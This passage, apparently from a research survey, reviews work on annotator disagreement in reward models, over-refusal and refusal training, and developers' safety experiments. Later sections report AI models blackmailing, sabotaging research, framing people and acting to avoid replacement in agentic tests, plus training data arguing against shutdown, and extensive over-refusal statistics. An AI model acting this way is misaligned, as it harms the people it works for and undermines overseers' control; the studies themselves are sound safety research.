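Votes alone also can't determine how wide the ranges should be. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. They add two labels for each answer, one showing whether its quality is above a low threshold and the other whether it is above a high one. In their experiments, a public reward model or a DeepSeek language model supplied these labels.

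They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on datasets with several votes per pair, then tested them on RewardBench. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Training method | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| Share of votes | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Mean and spread | 73.2 | 78.7 |
| Mean and spread, with threshold labels | 78.4–82.1 | 79.9–83.8 |

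Keeping the vote shares helped with one dataset and hurt with the other. The threshold labels helped with both, but only they gave the model a strong AI judge's assessment of every answer. The gain may therefore come from better information about quality rather than from representing disagreement better.

Fang and colleagues also trained a small language model against the reward models learned from MultiPref and used another reward model, UltraRM, to score its answers to 500 held-out prompts. The scores soon fell during training when the rewards were learned from majority labels or used plain means and spreads, but they stayed stable with threshold labels.

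### Agreement as a measure of strength

*ResponseRank*, a method by Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), uses agreement among reviewers as a sign of how strong a preference is. It ranks preference pairs from most to least agreed and trains the reward model to give larger margins to the pairs with more agreement. For two pairs with margins $s_1$ and $s_2$, where reviewers agreed more on the pair with margin $s_1$, training maximises

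$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary tie, which always ranks last. With a margin of 2 for the pair reviewers agreed on and 0.2 for the pair they were divided on, the product is 0.42. Swapping the margins lowers it to 0.11. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in both cases, because the recorded winners' margins are still 2 and 0.2.

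Kaufmann and colleagues trained on MultiPref and averaged 30 runs. Ranking by agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. RewardBench 2 draws on different sources from MultiPref, so this is direct evidence that information about disagreement can improve rankings on unseen cases.

Other signs of preference strength worked less well. Annotators' statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Response time didn't help, perhaps because MultiPref also asked annotators to explain their choices. Random rankings improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs but not on RewardBench 2. Some of the gain on MultiPref therefore has nothing to do with strength, while the gain on RewardBench 2 depends on real information about strength.

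The method treats all disagreement as weak preference. It would assign a small margin to a pair of answers if reviewers had strong but opposing preferences, and a large margin if they all mildly preferred the same answer. That may be good enough for ranking answers, but it doesn't identify cases where a minority would object strongly.

### Disagreement as noise

Removing disagreement makes the most sense when a question has a right answer. If one reviewer misses a false statement that three others notice, the dissenting vote gives no useful information about values. Errors in the answers were a factor in 24% of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues examined in HelpSteer2. Filtering also worked in the earlier experiment on HH-RLHF, where two reward models that chose low-loss pairs for each other scored much higher on RewardBench.

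*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats disagreement about which answer is better as a verifiable mistake and filters it out. It models only disagreement about how good the answers are, such as when one annotator calls the losing answer "normal" and another calls it "bad". By that definition, the diverging pairs in MultiPref would not count as valid disagreement.

Some developers discard training examples that reviewers disagree on, even when they consider the judgement subjective. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes social chatbots that decide when to add an image to a conversation. Several reviewers judged each training example, and the developers kept only those with high agreement on whether the moment was right and the image request suited the conversation. The model then learns from clear examples, but users will still create doubtful moments like those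 the developers removed.

### Disagreement as plural values

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that disagreement can be principled. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models to invented mental health messages, scoring eight qualities from 1 to 5.

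Agreement was poor on every quality. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. Reviewers disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of about 0.60 points, and least about answers on attention deficit disorder, at 0.46. The difference is modest but larger than chance would explain.

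In interviews, each psychiatrist described a consistent approach. The first looked for direct harm before anything else, the second asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third put most weight on cultural context. They disagreed most over how clearly an answer should state the limits of an AI system. The third psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. The first was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Of the answers the first psychiatrist rated 4, the third rated 96% a 2.

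Averaging those scores gives a 3, which matches neither standard. A developer who recorded the third psychiatrist's rule could choose whether to apply it to new answers, but the average doesn't correspond to any rule that could be applied. With only three experts, the study can't show how common each approach is among psychiatrists. It also measured only labels and trained no model on them.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking reviewers to pick a single best answer can make them appear to disagree. In the study, 20 people in Malaysia marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, and three people judged each of the 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support. For example, the date of Malaysia's independence can reasonably be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

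The 79% figure is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence, as some gave coherent local or practical grounds for an answer that a single-winner rule would discard. This study also analysed only labels.

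In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on answers to gender-related prompts. They then used DPO to train seven models on toxicity ratings combined in several ways, including keeping every rating and taking the majority. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did.

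This result is about what the models wrote, but it has two plausible explanations besides the value of disagreement. The 1,761 answers received 5,475 ratings, so keeping them all gave the models about three times as many examples. A model could also become less toxic by matching the judgments of the strictest raters, without representing the whole group any better.

### Choices without a settled preference

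Both readings assume that a vote expresses some preference, even if it is mistaken or unusual. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption, drawing on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from the wording.

Some people in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 16.7% of ratings on pairs of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

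Individual reviewers also disagree with their own earlier answers, so adding a second group of reviewers would not resolve this kind of disagreement. Learning a separate scoring rule for each person would not resolve it either, since there may be no stable rule to learn. A reward model could learn to respond to the wording that happened to sway people.

Less consistent annotators also rated requests as less harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Removing them reversed the majority's harm judgement on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a bias towards permissiveness. But a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 will also look consistent, so the correlation doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. The comparison of reworded prompts also used only seven pairs. The study measured labels, and the researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators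 would improve a reward model.

Their test can separate explanations for a split vote that a single round of votes cannot. If the same reviewers judge the pet question again a month later, with the two answers in the opposite order, those with settled views should make the same choice. If the split remains and the same people are on each side, differing values become the more likely explanation. If people switch sides, a developer can learn little from the original split about how anyone would judge a new case.

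### How many raters each item needs

Developers have to divide a fixed budget between more items and more ratings of each one. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) studied this choice for tests that compare two models. They built a simulator from real ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety, and of job-related posts, then varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500.

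The usual three to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often needed more than ten. Adding items helped more than adding raters when the test checked whether a model matches the majority, but adding raters was more effective when it checked whether the model captures the range of opinion. With the right balance between items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

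These numbers are for evaluation and may not apply to training, where a reward model can pool votes from many pairs with similar features. By these numbers, MultiPref's four votes per pair seem too few to test whether a model predicts disagreement accurately. Four votes can only record shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so they can't show a true 60–40 split. Finding the winner of a near tie also takes many votes, but that is a separate problem.

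### Whether a split carries over to new questions

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tests whether a model can learn to predict how people divide on questions it was not trained on. Jo trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions from a large American opinion survey, using the share of people who chose each option as the target rather than a single correct answer. On one question about federal spending on education, for example, 53.8% called an increase a top priority and 34.0% called it important but not a top priority.

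The test measured how far the model's probabilities would have to shift along the answer scale to match the real shares of people giving each answer. The average distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on held-out questions afterwards. Making the untrained model less confident by the same amount on every question reduced the distance only to 0.17. Training had therefore taught the model something about which questions divide people, and how, beyond lowering its confidence overall.

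Transfer to other topics was less dependable and varied with how closely the topics were related, as politics and trust in institutions are. Jo also trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people respond to an open question. The model's answers to new questions moved somewhat closer to the real spread of people's answers, but it lost some of its ability to write creatively. The same experiment on preference pairs could turn out differently, because survey respondents state their own opinions rather than compare a model's answers.

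## Refusal training near the line between harmful and harmless

When people disagree about an answer, it is often unclear what a model should have learned from their votes. Refusals are easier to study because a developer's policy has to specify whether the model should answer or decline each request. Reviewers still dispute some refusals, but once the policy settles a case, researchers can count both answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones as errors.

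A model can avoid answering harmful requests by refusing everything, or avoid refusing harmless ones by answering everything, so one error rate means little without the other. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested a public chat version of Mistral-7B. It answered 96% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, but also 69% and 78% of the requests in two sets of harmful ones.

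### XSTest and its paired prompts

The 96% comes from XSTest, a test of over-refusal that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. It has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, all written by hand. The safe prompts belong to ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, and violent verbs with harmless targets. The unsafe prompts use similar wording to ask for something harmful. Kim and Kim illustrate the contrast with "How do I blow up a balloon?" and "How do I blow up a house?" A model that reacts only to "blow up" will treat both prompts the same way and get one of them wrong.

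People can easily tell a balloon from a house, so XSTest's prompts are edge cases only in their wording. XSTest measures whether a model can recognize a safe request despite alarming words, but it doesn't cover requests that reviewers would argue about. It is also small enough that each safe prompt counts for 0.4 percentage points of the over-refusal rate, and a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

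### Adding harmless cases near the line

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, study the line between harmful and harmless requests within a single topic. They imagine a service, such as a civics tutor, that should answer factual questions about politics but refuse to write propaganda or targeted persuasion. Each of their boundary pairs contains a harmless and a harmful request about the same subject. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the force acted maliciously. Many people would see the second as a request for an ordinary opinion piece, but "harmful" here means forbidden by the service's policy. The researchers describe where to draw the line as a choice for each deployment.

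AI models produced all the training data, and no people labelled it. Qwen3-8B, the model being trained, wrote its own refusals after being instructed to refuse, and a classifier called WildGuard filtered out replies that weren't refusals. On the first attempt, this check discarded about 8,000 prompts, or 20% of the total, and the researchers point out that these may be the hardest ones. After repeated attempts with stronger instructions, only 79 prompts still had no refusal. The data contains mistakes that a reviewer might have caught, such as a published prompt about a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened.

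The model learned the refusals by imitation. On harmless prompts, training penalised it for moving away from its original answer probabilities. Neither part of the training used preference pairs.

The main experiment added about 5,000 harmless boundary prompts to 32,405 refusals. The researchers then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs of harmless and harmful boundary prompts. Wrongful refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2% (443 fewer), while correct refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7% (64 more harmful prompts answered). The gap between the two refusal rates widened from 59 to 84 points, so the model had not simply become more willing to answer everything.

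It is less clear how the model told the prompts apart. In both published pairs, the harmless prompt is a question that begins with "What", and the harmful one is a command to write or advocate something. A model that answered questions and refused commands would handle both pairs correctly without any judgement about politics. The same generator produced the training and test pairs, although from different source prompts, so a shortcut like this could work on the test pairs too. Testing the model on harmless commands and harmful questions would help rule it out.

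The improvement on factual questions about politics didn't extend to XSTest's harmless requests that sound dangerous. In a second comparison, training on harmless boundary prompts with answers checked by WildGuard cut Qwen's wrongful refusals on the new pairs from 53.0% to 4.6%, but its over-refusal rate on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. For a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrongful refusals on the pairs fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while the XSTest rate rose from 18.0% to 19.2%.

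Training on another dataset, FakeHarm, did reduce over-refusal on XSTest. FakeHarm contains about 12,000 harmless prompts with alarming wording, also checked with WildGuard. But ten of its 18 prompt types match XSTest's ten and supply three-quarters of the prompts, so this is much closer to an in-distribution result.

### Why fewer unsafe answers did not show better judgement

López-Ávila and colleagues also trained Qwen on refusals of harmful political prompts alone. Unsafe answers on three broader tests of harmful requests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, as judged by another classifier, LlamaGuard-3. But the model also refused 185 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest (74%), up from 5 (2%), so the drop in unsafe answers alone overstates how well the training carried over from political persuasion to other kinds of harm.

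If the model had learned nothing about harm and refused 74% of all requests at random, it would still answer 26% of the requests it used to answer unsafely. Its unsafe rate would fall to 0.26 × 26.3%, or 6.8%. Random refusal alone would produce about three-quarters of the improvement. Refusing whatever sounds most alarming could produce the rest, because harmful requests usually sound worse than XSTest's safe ones. The researchers conclude that they can't separate the safety gain from the rise in false refusals.

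Later results show what happens when the training data also includes harmless prompts. These are averages of two runs after twelve passes through the data, in per cent:

| Training data | Correct refusals, boundary pairs | Wrongful refusals, boundary pairs | Unsafe answers, broader tests | Wrongful refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 95.6 | 63.6 | 0.2 | 70.0 |
| Refusals and general harmless prompts | 89.8 | 31.0 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
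| Refusals, general harmless prompts and harmless boundary prompts | 87.4 | 1.8 | 19.0 | 9.0 |

The refusals-only model hadn't learned to tell harmful political prompts from harmless ones either, since it refused 64% of the harmless boundary prompts. When general harmless prompts were added to the training data, over-refusal on XSTest was almost as low as before training, but unsafe answers rose back to 20.6%, leaving only about 6 of the original 26 points of improvement. Those 6 points are a rough estimate of the real transfer, because the models in the table were also trained on slightly different sets of refusals.

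Safety and usefulness don't have to conflict this sharply. ThinkSafe, an earlier method, trained the same model on refusals of many kinds of harmful request. In the published results, the model gave unsafe answers an average of 5.6% of the time on the same three tests, with 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest. The test conditions may differ somewhat, but training on the relevant kinds of harm seems to work much better than relying on transfer from training on politics.

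The source of the harmless answers also affected the results. López-Ávila and colleagues kept almost the same general prompts but replaced another model's answers with Qwen's own, after checking that Qwen had not refused. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% with one set of refusals and from 25.2% to 4.4% with another. Two developers who review the same cases can therefore get quite different behaviour on new ones if they train on different answers.

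### Reasons without a refusal statement

Kim and Kim tested the effect of wording more directly. They divided refusals into a statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons that follow. They used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to rewrite refusals from an existing dataset so that they contained the statement, the reasons or both. They then fine-tuned each model to imitate one version of these AI-written refusals, adding 1,024 ordinary instructions to the training data. The harmful requests were the same in every version.

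The table shows the percentage of XSTest's harmless requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after training, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the judge:

| Safety examples | Statement only | Statement and reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48 | 39 | 71 |
| 512 | 32 | 37 | 75 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 36 | 71 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 35 | 70 |

With 1,024 safety examples, the model answered 71% of the harmless requests after training on reasons alone and 24% after training on refusal statements alone. Adding more refusal statements steadily increased over-refusal, while adding more reasons barely changed it. Length doesn't explain the gap, because a model trained on 256 examples with only the first sentence of the reasons, which was about as long as a refusal statement, still answered 74%.

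More specific reasons helped further. The model answered 80% of the harmless requests when the reasons named the forbidden action, such as counterfeiting money, and 66% when they mentioned only "this kind of behavior". Kutasov and colleagues have also tried explained answers in agent scenarios.

The reasons-only version did slightly worse on one test. With 256 examples, the reasons-only version of Llama answered 6 of 100 plainly harmful requests, while each of the other versions answered 2. On four tests that included disguised requests, it gave harmful answers about as often as the model trained on both statements and reasons (20% against 21%).

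Part of the problem is that refusal statements are repetitive. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every set of reasons, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 71% to 44%. The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, but it appeared only in the safety examples. The model could learn to use it whenever a request looked like one of those examples, and then continue with objections. This fits the rule from Lu and colleagues, which applies most directly to the first word of an answer. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of a fixed one raised the share answered from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% for reasons alone.

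In another experiment, refusal statements were added only to training requests that contained a chosen word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". Each word applied to about 51 of the 256 requests. After training with statements for "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless requests containing that word, compared with 88% when none of its training answers had a statement. Across four models and five words, the model trained with statements for a word always had the lowest or joint-lowest answer rate on harmless requests containing it. Some of the effect spread to other words. Llama answered 60% of the harmless money requests after training on reasons alone, but only 42% after training with statements attached to any of the other four words.

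The judging rules may exaggerate these differences. The judge counted any answer with an apology or disclaimer as a refusal, even if it went on to help, and a model trained on refusal statements is more likely to apologise first. Five graduate students checked the judge on 550 answers, and agreement was high (kappa 0.81). But all 550 came from a model trained on reasons alone, so the check didn't cover the answers most likely to mix an apology with help.

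### A closing phrase that spread

Training can also carry over to how a model ends its answers to new cases. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, built a dataset of 1,200 harmful prompts and 1,200 harmless ones that look harmful. To make the harmless ones, Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrote ordinary prompts until a safety classifier flagged them. Gemini also judged whether each result was still harmless. For example, it rejected a request to track a public official's private schedule but accepted one about monitoring the official's public appearances. Gemini then wrote the answers, and the researchers trained models to imitate them. One professional content reviewer checked 200 of the harmless cases and approved 91%, which suggests that about 100 of the 1,200 were unsuitable.

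Both halves of the dataset were needed to limit both unsafe answers and wrongful refusals. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on 2,400 examples of one kind or on an even mixture of both, then averaged its errors over several tests. Training on harmful prompts alone gave 2% unsafe answers but 56% wrongful refusals. Training on harmless look-alikes alone gave 27% unsafe answers and 18% wrongful refusals, and the mixture gave 4% and 28%.

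Results for the mixture varied widely between tests. The model wrongly refused 35% of safe prompts on XSTest and 11% on FalseReject, a harder set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. A model trained on WildJailbreak, a dataset about 100 times larger, wrongly refused 6% on XSTest and 49% on FalseReject. Li and colleagues modelled their rewriting process on the one behind FalseReject, so their training prompts probably resemble that test more closely than XSTest. On 500 new prompts from their own process, a model trained on the same mixture, but with a lower learning rate, wrongly refused only 1.4%.

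In the training data, 65.2% of the answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones end with a sentence of the form "I hope this … helps". The trained model ended 20.0% of its safe replies to jailbreaks the same way. When training included only the harmful half of the dataset, the figure was 0.0%. The closing sentence had therefore carried over from answers to harmless requests to replies to jailbreaks.

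Li and colleagues think the model had learned to handle both kinds of request the same way, by helping with the legitimate part and declining the risky part. Their published examples fit that account, but the researchers chose them by hand from cases that the judges had marked correct. The examples also show signs of a copied template. In one reply about forged documents, the model put the forbidden subject in square brackets. Gemini's instructions for writing the training answers contain a similar sentence with bracketed blanks, so the brackets probably came from there.

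When the model was asked how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game, it gave some tactical advice, then warned that destroying cities in games might distress players and declined to explain how to destroy a real one. The AI judge counted this as a successful answer. The model had applied the wording it learned to a new case, but it still treated a game as a possible threat.

### What preference pairs might change

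All three of these training experiments relied on imitation, which raises the probability of the example response and affects the alternatives only indirectly. Preference pairs could teach the difference between the balloon and house questions more clearly. A pair for the balloon question would mark an answer as better than a refusal, while a pair for the house question would mark the refusal as better. DPO would then lower the probability of a refusal on the balloon question and raise it on the house question.

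Preference pairs could also teach a model to avoid particular wording rather than to stop refusing harmless requests. Razin and colleagues found that DPO's implied scores often fail on paraphrases, so a model trained to avoid "I'm sorry, but I can't help" on harmless prompts might still refuse in other words. Siththaranjan and colleagues used preference pairs in their work on jailbreaks, but only to train reward models. Li and colleagues list EvoRefuse-Align, a dataset with about 3,000 harmless prompts that look malicious, as suitable for both imitation and DPO. Training one model with each method on those prompts, then testing both on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, would compare the two methods directly.

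### Errors across languages

Refusals also have to carry over to languages that are rare in the training data. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three public chat models in 23 languages. They used machine translations of existing English prompts and kept the original harmful or harmless labels. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in six with little online text, such as Yoruba and Khmer. GPT-4o-mini classified the replies and agreed with human labels on 92.5% of 600 examples. Most of its errors were answers it counted as refusals.

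The models might have failed to recognise the harmful requests, or recognised them and answered anyway. To find out, Aziz and colleagues compared the models' internal features for harmful and harmless prompts in the ten widely used languages:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\|\mu_H - \mu_N\|}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)^\top v$$

Here $\mu_H$ and $\mu_N$ are the average features for harmful and harmless prompts, and $v$ is the direction from one average to the other. The score $s(x)$ measures how far the features $h(x)$ of a new prompt point in that direction. This score still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most cases, so the distinction carried over better than refusal, which was supposed to depend on it. But harmful prompts scored lower in the six rarer languages than in the widely used ones, and adding more of $v$ to the features restored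 many refusals.

The researchers then built a correction that doesn't require retraining the language model. A small classifier, fitted to the labelled prompts, classifies each request as harmful or harmless. The method adds $v$ to the model's features for harmful requests and removes it for harmless ones. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rare language, correct refusals rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and wrongful refusals rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

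Many of the remaining errors were near the classifier's threshold. In Gemma, harmful prompts that the model still answered were 0.28 from the threshold on average, compared with 0.55 for those that the method had corrected. Harmless prompts that it newly refused were also closer than those it continued to answer (0.35 against 1.12). The other two models showed the same pattern, but closeness to the threshold can't explain every error. The classifier had correctly flagged 68% of the harmful requests that Qwen still answered and 50% of those that Llama still answered, but adding $v$ did not make the models refuse them.

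These prompts were clear-cut to people. Most were plainly harmful English requests, but translating them had moved them towards the classifier's threshold. Reviewing more disputed English requests might therefore miss them. For Llama, a classifier fitted only to the widely used languages made matters worse, reducing the gap between the rates of correct and wrongful refusals in the rare languages from 26.6 to 19.0 points. Adding the 64 examples from each rare language widened the gap to 41.5 points.

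## What AI developers report about training on hard cases

Refusals that worked in English carried over poorly to rare languages, and Anthropic met a similar problem when its Claude 4 models moved from chat to tool use. Developers can study such failures more closely than outsiders because they know the training data and can repeat part of the training with one thing changed. But they also choose which tests to run and which results to publish. In the experiments that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published, AI models wrote nearly all the training cases and made most of the judgements. The results therefore concern how training on hard cases carries over in general, and are only indirect evidence about training on cases that people reviewed.

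### From chat to tools

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible reasons why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in tests where it had tools. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training in other skills, such as coding, might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training, which was nearly all chat, might not have prepared the model for using tools, leaving it to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about treacherous machines.

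Several experiments led them to blame the gap for the misconduct. Misconduct fell when they improved the safety examples, and also when they left those examples unchanged but first trained the model on stories about well-behaved AI systems. It fell during reinforcement learning even in a model that had received neither change, which is hard to explain if the safety rewards had caused the problem. But that stage used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about the side effects of training in coding. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of the safety training apparently applied only to the character of Claude, not to AI assistants in general.

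The researchers then made the chat training slightly more like tool use. They kept the users' harmful requests unchanged but added descriptions of tools that were no help with the request, and made the background instructions more varied. When training included these modified chats, misconduct on the tool-using tests fell somewhat faster during reinforcement learning than with plain chats alone. The model never needed a tool in the modified chats, so part of the gap between chat and tool use may come from the mere presence of tools in the prompt. But the background instructions changed at the same time and could account for some or all of the gain.

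### Training on near copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the kind of situation in which it failed, but this reduced its average misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. They had Claude generate scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means, much as in the tests. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts, each of which a language model had checked to confirm that the AI resisted the temptation. Selecting transcripts by the preference model's score worked even worse, which fits the finding that that model was a poor judge of such situations.

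Changing the answers helped far more. The researchers generated new answers with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, then removed the instruction before training. The AI resisted the temptation in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it more often explained its ethical reasons for doing so. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when the dataset grew from roughly 30 million to 85 million tokens.

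### The difficult advice dataset

A low score on near copies of the training data is weak evidence about other situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a second dataset, called difficult advice, that looks quite unlike the tests. In it, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

In one randomly chosen example, the user manages computer security for a power grid. The rules require human approval for any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay this causes. The user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number, explains why the people who run the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval under the existing rule. This is an edge case because being helpful favors naming a figure, while preserving human oversight favors leaving the choice to others.

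Claude produced the dataset in six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave, into smaller parts.
2. For each part, invent situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem where a fair amount is at stake.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review the message and rewrite it, for instance to make it sound more like a real person.
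5. Draft an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Reread the whole conversation next to the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

No step has a person judge an answer. People contributed the constitution and the instructions for the pipeline. These are the average misconduct rates of Claude Sonnet 4 on the three tests:

| Training data | Misconduct |
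|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, resisting temptation | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged to 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | 19% |

Without the final rewrite, training on the difficult advice was barely better than no extra training. The situations were just as hard and the draft answers already followed an instruction to respect the constitution, so the choice of cases explains little of the gain. A developer with limited time for review would apparently do better to improve the answers to a few thousand hard cases than to collect many more cases with adequate answers.

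Training on difficult advice matched the best result from training on test-like scenarios, using about 1/28 as much data. It also did better on a broader audit, in which AI systems probe a model for many kinds of misbehaviour. The released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the audit of the experimental models is better evidence.

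AI systems wrote the cases, improved the answers and ran the audit. If these systems share a bias toward a certain style of ethical reasoning, the audit could favour models that have learned that style. Most of the experiments also used only two sizes of Claude, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how the methods work at other scales.

### Whether the reasons do the work

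Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right often works better than only showing it the action. Their comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reasons, because rewriting an answer can also make it longer or more cautious, or improve its advice. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, using models small enough to retrain after changing a single sentence.

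In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on mathematics answers that put the final result in a box, then asked questions on other subjects. After training on the examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training answer also began by stating the rule that final answers go in a box, the rate rose to 94.5%. When the training answers instead began with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which doesn't mention boxes, the rate was 62.5%, about 60% of the gain from stating the rule. Other neutral sentences helped less.

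The researchers have no explanation for this. The model may repeat the fixed sentence on a new question and then continue as it did in training, much as a fixed opening phrase encouraged over-refusal in Kim and Kim's experiments. A statement of the rule is also a weak reason, since it doesn't explain why anyone would want a box.

Two other experiments used fuller reasons. In one, the answers expressed concern for animals, and in the other, they argued that the model should not be shut down. A comparison version of each set kept the same practical recommendations but gave ordinary reasons for them. AI judges found that Qwen3.5-4B showed the intended trait more strongly on new prompts after training on the original answers than after training on the comparison version. Both versions contained reasons, so the content of a reason matters as well as its presence. Developers don't want models to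 resist shutdown, so the method can spread bad principles as well as good ones.

### How earlier documents change what cases teach

The cheese experiment described earlier, in which two models learned different values from identical chats, comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). A model spec is a document describing how a model should behave. Midtraining is a stage between the first training on general text and the later training on example conversations. In that stage, the model trains on AI-written documents that discuss the spec and explain the reasons behind it.

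The values carried over to topics well beyond cheese in both models, which were copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The copy trained on documents about affordability favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on documents about American values took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the chats about cheese showed these values less strongly, so both stages of training contributed.

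Documents might also resolve what the vote on the pet question leaves open. A model might answer the history student if the documents explain that the developer wants to protect animals, and refuse if they explain that the developer avoids the topic of physical punishment. Nobody has tested this with reviewers' votes, but the cheese result makes it plausible that a developer could settle the matter without collecting more votes.

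Li and colleagues then tested the method on safety. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, first on documents about a spec that encourages calm acceptance of being replaced, then on single-exchange chats consistent with it. In the test, the model played a company's email agent that learns it may be replaced and could prevent this by causing harm. The misconduct rate fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3. Training on chats alone, with the reasoning behind each answer written out, reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively.

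The documents may mainly reduce the number of example chats needed. With up to 80,000 chats, Qwen3 also reached almost zero misconduct without any documents, as long as the chats included written-out reasoning. At that point the test was too easy to show any remaining difference between the methods.

The team also compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one split them into many detailed rules. Explanations and detailed rules both reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

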